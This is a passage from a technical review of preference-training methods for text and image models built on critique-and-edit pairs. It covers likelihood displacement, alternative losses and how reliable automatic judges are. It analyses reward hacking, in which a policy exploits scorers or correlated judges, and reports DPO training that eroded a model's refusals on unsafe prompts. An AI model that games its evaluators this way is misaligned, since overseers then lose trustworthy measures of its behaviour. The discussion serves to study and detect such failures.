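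Two comparisons support this reading. Wang and colleagues used human-preferred answers from the same dataset in two ways. When the rejected answers came from that dataset too, 26% of attacks succeeded, but when the policy wrote them, 57% did. So outside answers aren't harmful in themselves. And Curci and colleagues first tried a pool of seven models in which three wrote only chosen answers and four wrote only rejected ones, and it barely improved on a single pair. In the nine-model pool, which mostly did better, three of the models wrote answers of both kinds. (The quality of the models changed as well, so this comparison isn't clean.)

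Shortcuts may not be the only reason that fixed roles fail. All six policies already had some safety training, so many of their own answers were probably safe. Always rejecting those answers would then teach the policy to avoid good refusals. This might explain why removing obvious shortcuts from one fixed-role dataset didn't help. Attacks succeeded 51% of the time before the changes, 49% after matching the average lengths, 60% after cleaning up the formatting and 53% after matching the answers' relevance. Relabeling the pairs with a reward model could address both problems.

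The studies' results also differ on ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues found almost no difference between the sources of data on five benchmarks, which were mostly multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. Curci and colleagues found the largest gaps on IFEval, where the model has to write its answers and habits of style can do more damage.

Adding more editors to a critique-and-edit pipeline therefore won't necessarily help. If five editors each leave a different trace and their edits are always preferred, each trace alone predicts only 60% of the labels, but a policy that learns all five can predict every label. Using the policy as its own editor isn't a complete solution either, because a model often writes differently when asked to revise. Reddy and colleagues' matched pictures avoid the problem because one image generator drew both the correct and the misspelled word.

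### Cancelling the trace

If the trace can't be removed, training can be designed to cancel its effects. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) did this for a model trained on 265 long articles that it had trouble recalling. The preference pairs used reference answers as the chosen answers and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. But about two thirds of the model's answers were factually right and differed from the reference only in style, and ordinary DPO made these less likely too.

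In style-debiased DPO, a judge model first checks whether each rejected answer is factually wrong. If it is, the pair keeps its label. If not, the label is reversed, and the pair gets the weight

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong. With 300 pairs and $p = 1/3$, 100 pairs push the policy toward the style of the reference answers. The other 200 push it away, each with a weight of ½, so the two effects cancel. The factual corrections in the first 100 pairs remain. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and it assumes that the difference in style is about the same in every pair.

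On closed-book questions about the articles, the model scored 56.2% before preference training. Ordinary DPO added at most 0.6 points at any learning rate or level of filtering that Yamamoto and Kawahara tried. A version of DPO that corrects only for length reached 57.3%, and style-debiased DPO reached 59.2% (58.6% on average over three runs). These scores come from the best checkpoint in each run, so they somewhat overstate performance.

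Yamamoto and Kawahara credit the reversed labels, because accuracy fell to 55.8% without them. But that run used a higher learning rate, at which style-debiased DPO reached only 56.6%, so removing the labels lowered accuracy by just 0.8 points at the same learning rate. A second experiment, on facts that change over time, provides better evidence. In that experiment, 85% of the pairs differed only in style. Accuracy was 88.5% before preference training, 73.8% after ordinary DPO and 98.2% after style-debiased DPO. Two other base models showed the same pattern.

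The same arithmetic could balance RPO's pairs. If edited images win 60% of the time, giving each flipped pair 1.5 times the weight of an unflipped one would make a trace equally common among preferred and rejected images. Doing this separately for each type of prompt would be safer, because the win rate may vary. The drawback is that failed edits would then supply half of the training signal, so the policy would learn more about what to avoid and less about what to aim for.

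Reweighting can't help a pipeline whose edits always win, because none of its pairs favour the unedited output. Such a pipeline could instead add ties, pairs of equally good outputs that differ in the unwanted feature. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes how to pick the most useful ties from a fixed pool when the training budget is limited. An editing pipeline could make its own ties by having the editor redraw an image without correcting anything, then labelling the pair at random. If half the dataset consisted of such ties, a trace found in every edited image would predict 75% of the labels instead of 100%. The ties would also counteract the policy's reliance on the trace more strongly as that reliance grew, because a randomly labelled pair has its lowest average loss when the margin is zero.

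## How should a model be trained on pairs that differ only slightly?

Training on a correctly labelled pair can make the policy less likely to produce the better output. DPO rewards only the gap between the chosen and rejected outputs, which can grow even as both become less likely. Pairs of similar outputs seem especially prone to this, which is a problem for critique-and-edit pipelines because edited pairs are useful mainly for their similarity. Researchers have since proposed several losses to address this.

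### How the gap can grow while both outputs lose

Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 and that of the rejected answer by 15. The gap has widened by 10, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the scaled margin is 1.0, and the DPO loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.31. But the policy is now about 150 times less likely to write the chosen answer than before training. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer had gained 5 and the rejected one had lost 5.

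Any probability that the chosen answer loses in training has to go to other answers. This would do no harm if it went to a paraphrase of the chosen answer, but Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found much worse cases of what they call likelihood displacement. They trained small language models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was one of the words that gained most.

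Their explanation starts from the vector that a language model stores for each token. The model scores a token by multiplying its vector with the model's internal state, and training on this pair moves the state toward "No" minus "Never". As a made-up example, let each vector have two numbers, one for negativity and one for plainness:

- "No" is (3, 1), "Never" is (4, 0) and "Yes" is (−3, 1).
- "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1).
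- Moving in that direction changes the scores in proportion to −2 for "No", −4 for "Never" and +4 for "Yes".

"No" gains on "Never", as DPO requires, but "Yes" gains on both. (Training also changes the vectors themselves, which this sketch ignores.)

The same thing can happen with whole answers. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each prompt in a set of unsafe prompts, marked refusals as better than compliance, and trained the model with DPO. Its refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the model mostly learned to prefer one refusal to another, and probability shifted to harmful answers.

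### Why similarity makes it worse

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when both outputs move in the same direction. Let $v_w$ be the gradient of the chosen output's log-probability, meaning the direction in which the policy's weights would have to move to raise it fastest, and let $v_l$ be the same for the rejected output. A small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities by amounts proportional to

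$$\Delta_w = \|v_w\|^2 - v_w \cdot v_l \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_l = v_w \cdot v_l - \|v_l\|^2$$

For example, suppose the gradients $v_w$ and $v_l$ have squared lengths of 4 and 9. If they have little in common, with a dot product of 1, the chosen output changes by +3 and the rejected one by −8. If they point in nearly the same direction, with a dot product of 5, the changes are −1 and −4. The gap still grows in the second case, but the chosen output also becomes less likely.

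In simplified models, Yuan and colleagues show that the product grows as the two answers share more tokens. Edited pairs are attractive because their shared words largely cancel out of the margin, but this cancellation also means the loss does little to stop an update from lowering those words' probability as a side effect.

Pal and colleagues had already noticed in *Smaug* (2024) that chosen answers lose probability when few edits separate the two answers. Their remedy, DPO-Positive, matches ordinary DPO as long as the chosen answer is at least as likely as it was under the reference model. Below that point, it subtracts a penalty from the margin:

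$$\beta\big(\rho_w - \rho_l - \lambda \max(0, -\rho_w)\big)$$

With $\lambda = 5$, the example of −5 and −15 has a margin of $0.1 \times (10 - 25) = -1.5$ and a loss of 1.70, far worse than at the start of training. But the protection isn't complete, because the loss would be back at 0.31 if the rejected answer fell by 40 instead of 15.

Razin and colleagues disagree that the number of edits is what matters. They add up the model's internal states over each answer, giving $H_w$ and $H_l$, and calculate

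$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This score applies Yuan and colleagues' condition to internal states instead of gradients. A high score predicts that the chosen answer will lose probability. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, while edit distance barely predicted the loss.

So counting changed words may not reveal which pairs are dangerous. But this result may not carry over to a dataset where every pair is an edit, because UltraFeedback's answers come from different models. In the version D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured, paired answers shared only 18% of their tokens.

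Filtering by a length-adjusted version of this score prevented the collapse in refusals, and raised the refusal rate more than adding a supervised term to the loss did. However, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, and the collapse returned when they kept more than 15%. A critique-and-edit pipeline that filtered this strictly could lose most of its pairs.

### Is falling probability always harmful?

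Later work treats displacement as less serious in ordinary training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes a loss, SquareDPO, that limits displacement much better than DPO does. The paper reports that SquareDPO does slightly better than DPO in coding, worse in science and technical subjects, and about the same elsewhere. If displacement were what held DPO back, SquareDPO should have done clearly better. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), which links displacement to a small number of outlier tokens, also accepts that DPO improves a model's answers despite it.

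*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that lowering the probability of rejected answers helps DPO do better on unfamiliar prompts than supervised training does. A loss that protected the chosen answer by ignoring the rejected one could lose that advantage.

*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce the interference between the two answers. It found that 69 kinds of token accounted for 86% of the overlap within pairs in a common dataset. Its version of DPO leaves the most frequent tokens, such as "the", commas and formatting marks, out of the margin. This made the chosen and rejected gradients less alike at every checkpoint measured. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.7% with DPO to 52.8% with the mask. The mask would suit edits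 that correct a name or number better than edits that fix punctuation or layout, whose corrected tokens would get no direct weight.

In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the pairs that a filter would discard but don't train on them with a DPO-style loss. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the policy's output layer and checks whether each one makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then combines the results into an update. They report better results than existing methods across several model families. This seems more natural than discarding near-identical pairs, since the test checks each answer's likelihood separately instead of the gap between them.

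### Anchored Preference Optimization

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that the right direction for the chosen answer depends on how good it is compared with the policy. If the policy usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10, it shouldn't learn to imitate a chosen answer worth 8, even if the rejected one is worth only 6. Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) therefore has two versions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(\beta\rho_w) + \sigma(\beta\rho_l)$$

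$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(\beta\rho_w) - \sigma\big(\beta(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)$$

APO-zero pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down, which fits chosen answers that are better than the policy's own. APO-down pushes both down, and the rejected answer further, which fits chosen answers that are worse. The earlier example shows how their preferences differ from DPO's (lower is better):

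| Change in log-probability | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen 0, rejected 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Chosen −5, rejected −15 | 0.31 | −0.20 | −0.35 |
| Chosen +5, rejected −5 | 0.31 | −0.24 | −0.11 |

DPO is indifferent between the last two rows, while APO-zero favours the rise and APO-down the fall.

APO-zero can't guarantee that the chosen answer's probability rises, because the two answers still share the policy's weights. Its first step points in the same direction as DPO's, but its pull on each answer weakens as that answer moves away from its starting point. With the chosen answer at −5 and the rejected answer at −15, the pull on the chosen answer is about 1.6 times the pull on the rejected one. Given the overlapping gradients from before (4, 9 and a product of 5), that is enough to make the chosen answer gain probability instead of losing it.

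D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared the losses on CLAIR's revisions, in which GPT-4-turbo had improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers. The MixEval-Hard figures are average changes in percentage points over all 18 checkpoints:

| Loss | MixEval-Hard, June | MixEval-Hard, August | AlpacaEval | Answer length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −1.68 | +2.77 | +2.65 | +966 |
| Paired KTO | +0.79 | +2.92 | +4.33 | +160 |
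| Supervised | −0.91 | +0.92 | −0.47 | +6,108 |
| APO-zero | +2.93 | +4.39 | +5.08 | +520 |
| APO-down | −5.22 | −3.61 | −6.30 | +2,559 |

With the same pairs, APO-zero scores highest on all three tests, so the choice of loss clearly matters. It beats DPO by 4.6 points on the June questions but by only 1.6 on the August ones, where DPO also improved the model. The June result is therefore weak evidence that training on revisions with DPO damages a model.

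The training curves help explain the ranking. On held-out pairs, DPO behaved like APO-zero at first and like APO-down for the rest of training. APO-down was the wrong choice here because GPT-4-turbo's revisions were probably better than what Llama would write. The curves also show that a wide gap doesn't guarantee that the policy will favor the revisions. Even after training, it was still more likely to write the rejected answers, because the revisions had started out much less likely.

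The rule for choosing a version fits only some of the results on the other datasets. When weaker models had written most of the chosen answers, APO-down did better on average, as expected. It also did better on average when a judge picked between Llama's own answers, although D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero there, based on the best checkpoint. When GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers from scratch, APO-zero lowered the August score by 12 points on average. A suitable loss evidently can't make up for pairs that differ in too many irrelevant ways.

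Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* reports that SmolLM3's developers compared several losses for the released 3-billion-parameter model and chose APO-zero, which raised accuracy on an instruction-following test by 15 to 20 points over the supervised model. They paired a strong model's answers with a weak model's, so the result is some evidence for APO-zero but doesn't show how well it works on pairs made by editing.

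Relabelling complicates the choice between APO versions. In RPO, the original is the chosen output in about 40% of pairs, and it may be no better than what the policy already produces. APO-zero would still raise its likelihood. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest choosing the version for each pair, perhaps using a reward model's scores, which seems sensible for a dataset that mixes successful and failed edits.

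### Protecting the chosen image

Diffusion models have the same problem, with denoising error in place of probability. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that Stable Diffusion 1.5's error rose on both the chosen and the rejected images during Diffusion-DPO training. The margin kept improving because the error rose faster on the rejected images. In long runs, the generated images developed oversaturated colours and odd textures.

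Their safeguard scales down the rejected image's part of each update. Let $v_w$ and $v_l$ now be the gradients of the two denoising errors. The rejected gradient gets the weight

$$\lambda = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\|v_w\|^2}{v_w \cdot v_l}$$

with a maximum of 1. If the product is zero or negative, pushing the rejected image away doesn't harm the chosen one, and the weight stays at 1. The constant $\mu$ adds caution. In the running example, with a squared length of 4, a product of 5 and $\mu = 0$, the weight is 0.8. The chosen image's error then changes by $4 - 0.8 \times 5 = 0$, so it gets no worse.

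Calculating this from the policy's weights would be slow, so Fu and colleagues use gradients with respect to the predicted noise, which makes the guarantee only approximate. The guarantee also holds only for small steps. A training step took 184 seconds with their method, compared with 183 for plain Diffusion-DPO and 314 for the full calculation.

They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on human comparisons from Pick-a-Pic and scored the images with automatic scorers:

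| Training | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SD 1.5, HPSv2 | SDXL, ImageReward | SDXL, HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.05 | 0.270 | 0.90 | 0.290 |
| Supervised, on the chosen images | 0.66 | 0.284 | 0.85 | 0.288 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.17 | 0.274 | 1.02 | 0.293 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.37 | 0.278 | – | – |
| Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard | 0.62 | 0.283 | 1.03 | 0.294 |

Simple supervised training does slightly better than the safeguard on both measures for Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the safeguard also looks very effective there. Most of the safeguard's gain may come from nearly ignoring the rejected images, because $\mu$ was 0.9 for that model, which cuts the rejected image's weight to a tenth of the safe limit whenever the limit is 1 or less. SDXL is the better test, because supervised training made it worse while the safeguard still improved slightly on Diffusion-DPO. Fu and colleagues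 also trained Ovis-U1, a newer model that both generates and edits images, on about 33,000 pairs covering both tasks. The safeguard raised its score on DPG-Bench, a test of detailed prompts, from 83.8 with DPO to 84.8.

The safeguard has a drawback for edited images. Under Diffusion-DPO, the unchanged parts of the two images mostly cancel. If the rejected image has a tenth of the weight, the policy also learns to reproduce those parts, including any blur or odd colour the editor left in them. APO-zero and DPO-Positive also weaken this cancellation, though this should matter less for text if the policy wrote the shared words. For closely matched images, a small $\mu$ is probably the better starting point.

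### Two kinds of reward hacking in sparse data

A policy can also learn too much from a single unlucky label. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, describe two ways this happens when an output appears in few comparisons. In Type I reward hacking, the policy starts producing a poor output that won by chance, and in Type II it stops producing a good output that lost by chance. Chance wins are common under the Bradley-Terry formula, since an output whose reward is one point lower still wins 27% of the time.

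They prove that DPO is vulnerable to both, using examples with only three possible outputs and rewards between 0 and 1. In the Type I example, DPO has at least a 10% chance of ending up more than 0.15 below the best available policy. In the Type II example, it starts with the best policy and loses more than 0.1. Collecting more comparisons overall doesn't help if the output in question remains rare, and neither does staying close to the reference model.

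POWER counters Type I reward hacking by optimising for the least favourable rewards that still fit the comparisons. In practice, its loss compares average log-probabilities per token, which reduces the effect of length, and adds a supervised term that raises the probability of the chosen outputs. This term supports an output each time it is chosen, so frequent winners get much more support than an output that won by luck. It also directly counteracts any fall in the probability of chosen outputs.

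POWER alone still fails in the Type II example, so Rashidinejad and Tian add dynamic labels. Each label starts at 1, meaning full trust, and drifts toward the value at which the pair would no longer change the policy. For an output that won its only comparison, that value is the policy's current probability of preferring it. If the policy started out 90% sure that the other output was better, the label drifts from 1 toward 0.1. The policy learns a common comparison before the label has moved far, but a rare comparison's label moves before the policy can learn it, so the policy stays close to where it began. Refined DPO's soft labels also give each pair a stopping point, but they come from an outside scorer.

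Rashidinejad and Tian tested the losses on Llama-3-8B. "Base" means existing pairs from other models, and "instruct" means pairs sampled from the policy and labelled by a reward model. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Pairs | Before | DPO | DPO plus supervised term | POWER | POWER with dynamic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, base | 8.0 | 18.5 | 18.3 | 29.6 | 31.5 |
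| HelpSteer2, instruct | 33.4 | 40.9 | 39.9 | 43.5 | 47.2 |
| UltraFeedback, base | 4.8 | 22.5 | 19.1 | 23.7 | 27.0 |
| UltraFeedback, instruct | 33.4 | 44.2 | 46.0 | 46.9 | 49.0 |

Dynamic labels helped in every row. Adding a supervised term to DPO helped in only one row, so protecting the chosen answer can't be the whole reason for POWER's lead. On school maths problems, DPO lowered the HelpSteer2 base model's score by 4.6 points, and Rashidinejad and Tian's full method lowered it by 0.6. These results fit the theory, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from less reward hacking.

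In a critique-and-edit dataset, nearly every output appears in just one comparison, so both types of hacking are a concern. If a reward model wrongly prefers a spoiled edit to a good original, the pair can cause Type I hacking for the edit and Type II for the original. But POWER's theory is about random errors, whereas a reward model that always prefers warmer colours makes the same error in thousands of pairs, which affects the loss in the same way as a well-supported preference.

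### What better pairs can't supply

DPO can lower the probability of corrected outputs even if the critic and editor make no mistakes and every pair shows a fault and its correction, correctly labeled. A pair ranks two outputs, but it doesn't record whether the better one improves on what the policy would otherwise produce, or which outputs should become more likely when both become less likely. The loss has to make an assumption about this, and DPO's loss doesn't make one.

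Developers can easily get some of the missing information by scoring a sample of the policy's current outputs alongside the chosen ones before deciding whether to make the chosen ones likelier. They can also track the chosen outputs' log-probability or denoising error on held-out pairs. If the log-probability falls or the error rises, they can look at what the policy produces instead. These checks matter more for RPO's edited images, because Zhao and colleagues trained on them with plain Diffusion-DPO, which does nothing to stop the chosen image from becoming less likely.

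## Do the gains hold for new prompts, models and judges?

Zhao and colleagues report that RPO improves two image generators on unfamiliar prompts, according to four automatic scorers. Their evidence that the gains hold is strongest for new prompts. The gains are much smaller on the better generator, and their size on the other depends heavily on the scorer.

### New prompts

The main test uses 500 prompts from the test portion of Pick-a-Pic, the dataset that also supplied the human comparisons for training. Zhao and colleagues added two prompt sets that are less similar to the training data. PartiPrompts is a varied collection from another source. The HPSv2 prompt set, which shares its name with a scorer, covers photos, paintings, anime and concept art.

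After Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on between 5,000 and 100,000 human comparisons, further training on RPO pairs raised its scores at every dataset size and on all three prompt sets. The gain grew with the amount of data and was clearest for paintings and concept art.

So the policy learned something that isn't specific to Pick-a-Pic's prompts. But it may have learned to exploit the scorer, which can also work on new prompts. If a scorer gives higher scores to saturated colours, a policy that saturates every picture will score higher on photos, paintings and anime alike. Testing on new prompts can therefore show that a policy has memorised its training pairs, but we need a new judge to detect reward hacking.

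The comparison isn't quite fair either, since at each size the model with RPO pairs had more data and more training than the one without. The closest to an equal-budget comparison is between a model trained on 200,000 human comparisons and one trained on 100,000 human comparisons and then 100,000 RPO pairs. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, the mixed model scored higher on all four scorers, though only barely on one. But it also trained in two stages. If the second stage measured drift from the model the first stage produced, as is usual, the policy could move further from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 at the same $\beta$.

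Zhao and colleagues also tested a checkpoint that Wallace and colleagues had trained on nearly a million human comparisons. The mixed model beat it on every main scorer except the aesthetic one. Zhao and colleagues say the mixed model used an order of magnitude less data, which is true if only human comparisons are counted. With the RPO pairs included, it used about a fifth as much.

### New models

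These are the main results on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts:

| Generator | Training pairs | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | None | 20.33 | 0.1733 | 5.949 | 0.2622 |
| SD 1.5 | 100,000 human | 20.66 | 0.2784 | 6.044 | 0.2650 |
| SD 1.5 | 200,000 human | 20.74 | 0.3638 | 6.088 | 0.2657 |
| SD 1.5 | 100,000 human, then 100,000 RPO | 20.75 | 0.4395 | 6.113 | 0.2663 |
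| SD 1.5 | 100,000 human, relabelled by ImageReward | 20.45 | 0.3913 | 6.097 | 0.2645 |
| SD 1.5 | The same relabelled pairs, then 100,000 RPO | 20.54 | 0.5252 | 6.105 | 0.2660 |
| SDXL | None | 21.74 | 0.8473 | 6.551 | 0.2692 |
| SDXL | 100,000 human | 21.92 | 0.9183 | 6.566 | 0.2706 |
| SDXL | 100,000 human, then 100,000 RPO | 21.89 | 0.9353 | 6.585 | 0.2707 |

Training SDXL on the RPO pairs raised its ImageReward score by 0.017, about a tenth of the rise on Stable Diffusion 1.5. HPSv2 barely changed, and PickScore fell slightly, from 21.92 to 21.89. Zhao and colleagues didn't train SDXL on 200,000 human comparisons, so it's unclear whether more human data would have done better.

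The edited images may not have been good enough for SDXL. They averaged 0.469 on ImageReward, 21.61 on PickScore and 6.161 on aesthetics, and untrained SDXL scores higher on all three. The edited images scored higher only on HPSv2, with 0.281 against SDXL's 0.269. The comparison is rough because the prompts may differ, but the better image in a pair was probably often worse than what SDXL would have generated without training. APO-down is meant for such pairs, but Zhao and colleagues used plain Diffusion-DPO.

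A better editor might fix this. Zhao and colleagues used the original ControlNet and mention an SDXL version as an option for later work. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL are older models from the same family, so success on both would be weak evidence that the gains hold for current generators. Agarwal and colleagues tested their critic with a newer generator and a different editor, but they didn't train a generator on the results.

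### New judges

The four scorers use different scales, so a lead of 0.01 on PickScore can't be compared directly with a lead of 0.076 on ImageReward. One way to put them on a common scale is to divide each lead by what 200,000 human comparisons achieved over no training at all:

| Scorer | Gain from 200,000 human comparisons | Further lead of the mixed model | Lead as a share of that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
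| PickScore | 0.41 | 0.01 | 2% |
| HPSv2 | 0.0035 | 0.0006 | 17% |
| Aesthetic | 0.139 | 0.025 | 18% |
| ImageReward | 0.191 | 0.076 | 40% |

The smallest and largest leads both come from scorers connected to the training data. PickScore was trained on people's choices in Pick-a-Pic, so it probably favours the model that trained on more of those choices. ImageReward may favour the mixed model, because it is the scorer Zhao and colleagues name when they describe relabelling.

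They don't say which scorer labelled the 100,000 RPO pairs used for training, but the results are weak evidence that it was ImageReward. Training on human pairs relabelled with ImageReward raised the ImageReward score by 1.8 for each point gained in PickScore. Training on the RPO pairs gave the same ratio, compared with 1.1 for the second 100,000 human comparisons and 0.3 for the first 100,000. However, the edits might simply improve whatever ImageReward measures.

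A high ImageReward score is also weak evidence that editing helped. Training on 100,000 of the relabelled human pairs, with no critic or editor involved, gave a score of 0.391, higher than the 0.364 from 200,000 pairs with human labels.

Measured by HPSv2 and the aesthetic scorer, the mixed model's lead is 17% to 18%, which is probably a fairer estimate. HPSv2 isn't fully independent, because Zhao and colleagues used it to choose the critic and the instruction writer. They didn't use the aesthetic scorer for those choices, but it rates only how an image looks, not whether it matches the prompt.

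On a cautious reading, 100,000 RPO pairs helped Stable Diffusion 1.5 about as much as another 100,000 human comparisons, and perhaps a bit more. That would still be valuable, because nobody has to label the RPO pairs by hand. The evidence that they are better than human comparisons is much weaker.

Zhao and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the smallest differences could be noise. They also give two PickScores for what seems to be the same mixed model, 20.75 in the main results and 21.02 in a later comparison, although its other three scores are identical in both places. One of the PickScores may be a typo, but the difference between them is 27 times the model's lead on that metric.

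They also don't report human ratings of the trained models' images, or a full-scale control in which the same editor works without a critique. Their small test of critics comes closest to such a control. GPT-4o's two-step version, which includes a critique, beat its one-step version on all four scorers, and this mildly supports including a critique. The evidence for their choice of critic looks weaker, because LLaVA-Critic led on ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 but came last on aesthetics.

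### What the scorers can't see

Agreement between scorers means less if they share the same weaknesses. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, gave reward models one image and two descriptions, only one of them correct, and checked which description got the higher score. Because the image stays the same, a scorer can't succeed by picking the prettier picture. Guessing would be right 50% of the time:

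| Scorer | Arrangement of the same objects | Spatial relations | Position | Counting | Spotting an object that isn't there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 56.8% | 51.8% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 96.1% |
| PickScore | 54.6% | 51.7% | 50.6% | 52.8% | 81.6% |
| HPSv2 | 54.2% | 48.9% | 50.0% | 56.2% | 91.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.4% | 89.2% | 97.0% | 70.5% | 98.3% |

On an easier counting test, the three reward models were right 63% to 80% of the time, so they have some ability to count. But if RPO had taught Stable Diffusion 1.5 to put the cup on the wrong side of the plate, their scores would hardly have dropped. Hong and colleagues found a similar weakness in detecting visible defects. When all three scores rise, the most likely explanation is that the images look better or contain more of the requested objects.

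The last row of the table shows an ordinary vision-language model that answered whether the picture was a good image of the description. It would make a useful extra judge for RPO. But turning such a model into a reward model can make it worse. HPSv3 started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and lost 16.6 points on the arrangement test after training on human preferences.

Su and colleagues blame the preference data, in which a better-looking image can be preferred even if it doesn't match its prompt. Adding pairs with one image and two prompts improved their reward model's visual reasoning without reducing its accuracy on human preferences. Reinforcement learning with that reward model raised GenEval scores by an average of 5.5%.

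### Was the million-pair model overfitted?

Zhao and colleagues found that the model trained on nearly a million human comparisons did well on some scorers and less well on others. They take this as a sign of overfitting to narrow preference signals, and they may be right, but uneven scores also have simpler explanations.

The most obvious explanation for uneven scores, other than overfitting, is conflict within the preference data. Li and colleagues found that the winning image in preference datasets is often worse than the losing one in some respects. A policy that learns those choices accurately will make the same trade-offs on new prompts.

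The mixed model beat the other model even on PickScore with Pick-a-Pic prompts, where overfitting to the tastes of Pick-a-Pic's users should have helped the other model most. At a smaller scale, all four scores also rose as the human data grew from 100,000 to 200,000 comparisons, so any decline from adding more would have to start later.

The same reasoning would imply that RPO also causes overfitting, since RPO pairs raised three scores on SDXL and lowered PickScore. Those results are too little evidence to conclude that the model overfitted. A better test would track one training run over time, with held-out pairs and human raters.

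### When the judge is related to the data

A judge is less informative if it resembles the model that labelled or edited the training pairs. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a labeller's score is the true quality of an output plus an error, and a judge's score is the same quality plus an error of its own. Let $V_q$ be the variance in quality between outputs, $V_e$ the variance of each model's error, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two errors. Suppose the errors are unrelated to quality and all the scores follow normal distributions. If selecting outputs by the labeller's score raises that score by $\Delta$ on average, then

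$$\text{gain in quality} = \Delta\,\frac{V_q}{V_q+V_e} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{gain according to the judge} = \Delta\,\frac{V_q+\rho V_e}{V_q+V_e}$$

For example, if quality and error vary equally and selection raises the labeller's score by one point, true quality rises by half a point. The score from a judge whose errors are uncorrelated with the labeller's ($\rho = 0$) also rises by half a point. With $\rho = 0.5$ the judge's score rises by 0.75, and if the judge is the same model as the labeller it rises by a full point, twice the real improvement. Training for thousands of steps can exaggerate the improvement further, because it can push the policy towards outputs on which the error is unusually large.

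An editor can cause the same problem without labelling anything. Language models often rate text more highly when it resembles their own. If GPT-4 Turbo writes the chosen answers and also judges the trained model, it may reward its own phrasing. This may have affected the CLAIR experiment. Imitating GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers brought a large gain on AlpacaEval, whose standard judge is GPT-4 Turbo, but a much smaller gain on questions with known answers.

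Choosing a judge from another company helps, but the two judges may still make the same errors. In Zhou's experiment with school maths problems, judges from other model families also gave undeservedly high scores to a policy trained to score well with one judge. Checks that don't depend on a model's judgement are safer. This favours CAPS, whose gains include instruction-following tests that a program can grade. Human ratings are the natural choice for pictures.

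### Text models trained on improved answers

The problem of related judges is easy to see in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025), which studied what happens when the chosen answers get better. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 16 new answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, without a critic or an editor. A Skywork reward model scored them along with the existing chosen answer, and the highest-scoring answer became the new chosen one. After a round of DPO, the trained model wrote another 16 answers per prompt for a second round.

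Kim and colleagues compared two models by having each write eight answers to a prompt and counting a win for the model whose best answer scored higher. After two rounds, their model won 58.6% of comparisons against one trained with DPO on the original pairs. But Skywork was both labeller and judge, so $\rho$ was 1. The "out-of-distribution" prompts also came from UltraFeedback's validation set, so they were new but of the same kind as the training prompts.

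The study does have a control that RPO lacks. Kim and colleagues trained another model for two rounds on the original pairs, updating only the reference model between rounds. The model trained on improved answers beat this control 54.1% of the time. About half of its apparent advantage therefore seems to come from the extra round of training, so a similar control would be useful for RPO's two-stage model.

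Kim and colleagues looked for reward hacking by running four standard benchmarks, and concluded that there was no consistent sign of it:

| Benchmark | DPO on original pairs | One round of improved answers | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 64.0% | 62.9% | 61.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.9% | 55.2% | 57.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 80.5% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
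| IFEval (following instructions) | 76.2% | 76.2% | 68.6% |

That conclusion is too generous, because after two rounds all four scores were lower than with the original pairs, and IFEval had dropped by 7.6 points while Skywork's score kept rising. Kim and colleagues had said that worse benchmark results would be a warning sign. However, Skywork may not have caused the drop. Kim and colleagues don't report these benchmarks for the control model, so the second round of training could have lowered the scores whatever the answers were.

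Zhang's Llama 3-8B replication of Constitutional AI uses a method closer to critique and editing, and shows a similar pattern. Training made the model more harmless, but it also conversed less well and gave looping answers. A test of harmlessness alone would have missed these problems and made the training look like a clear success.

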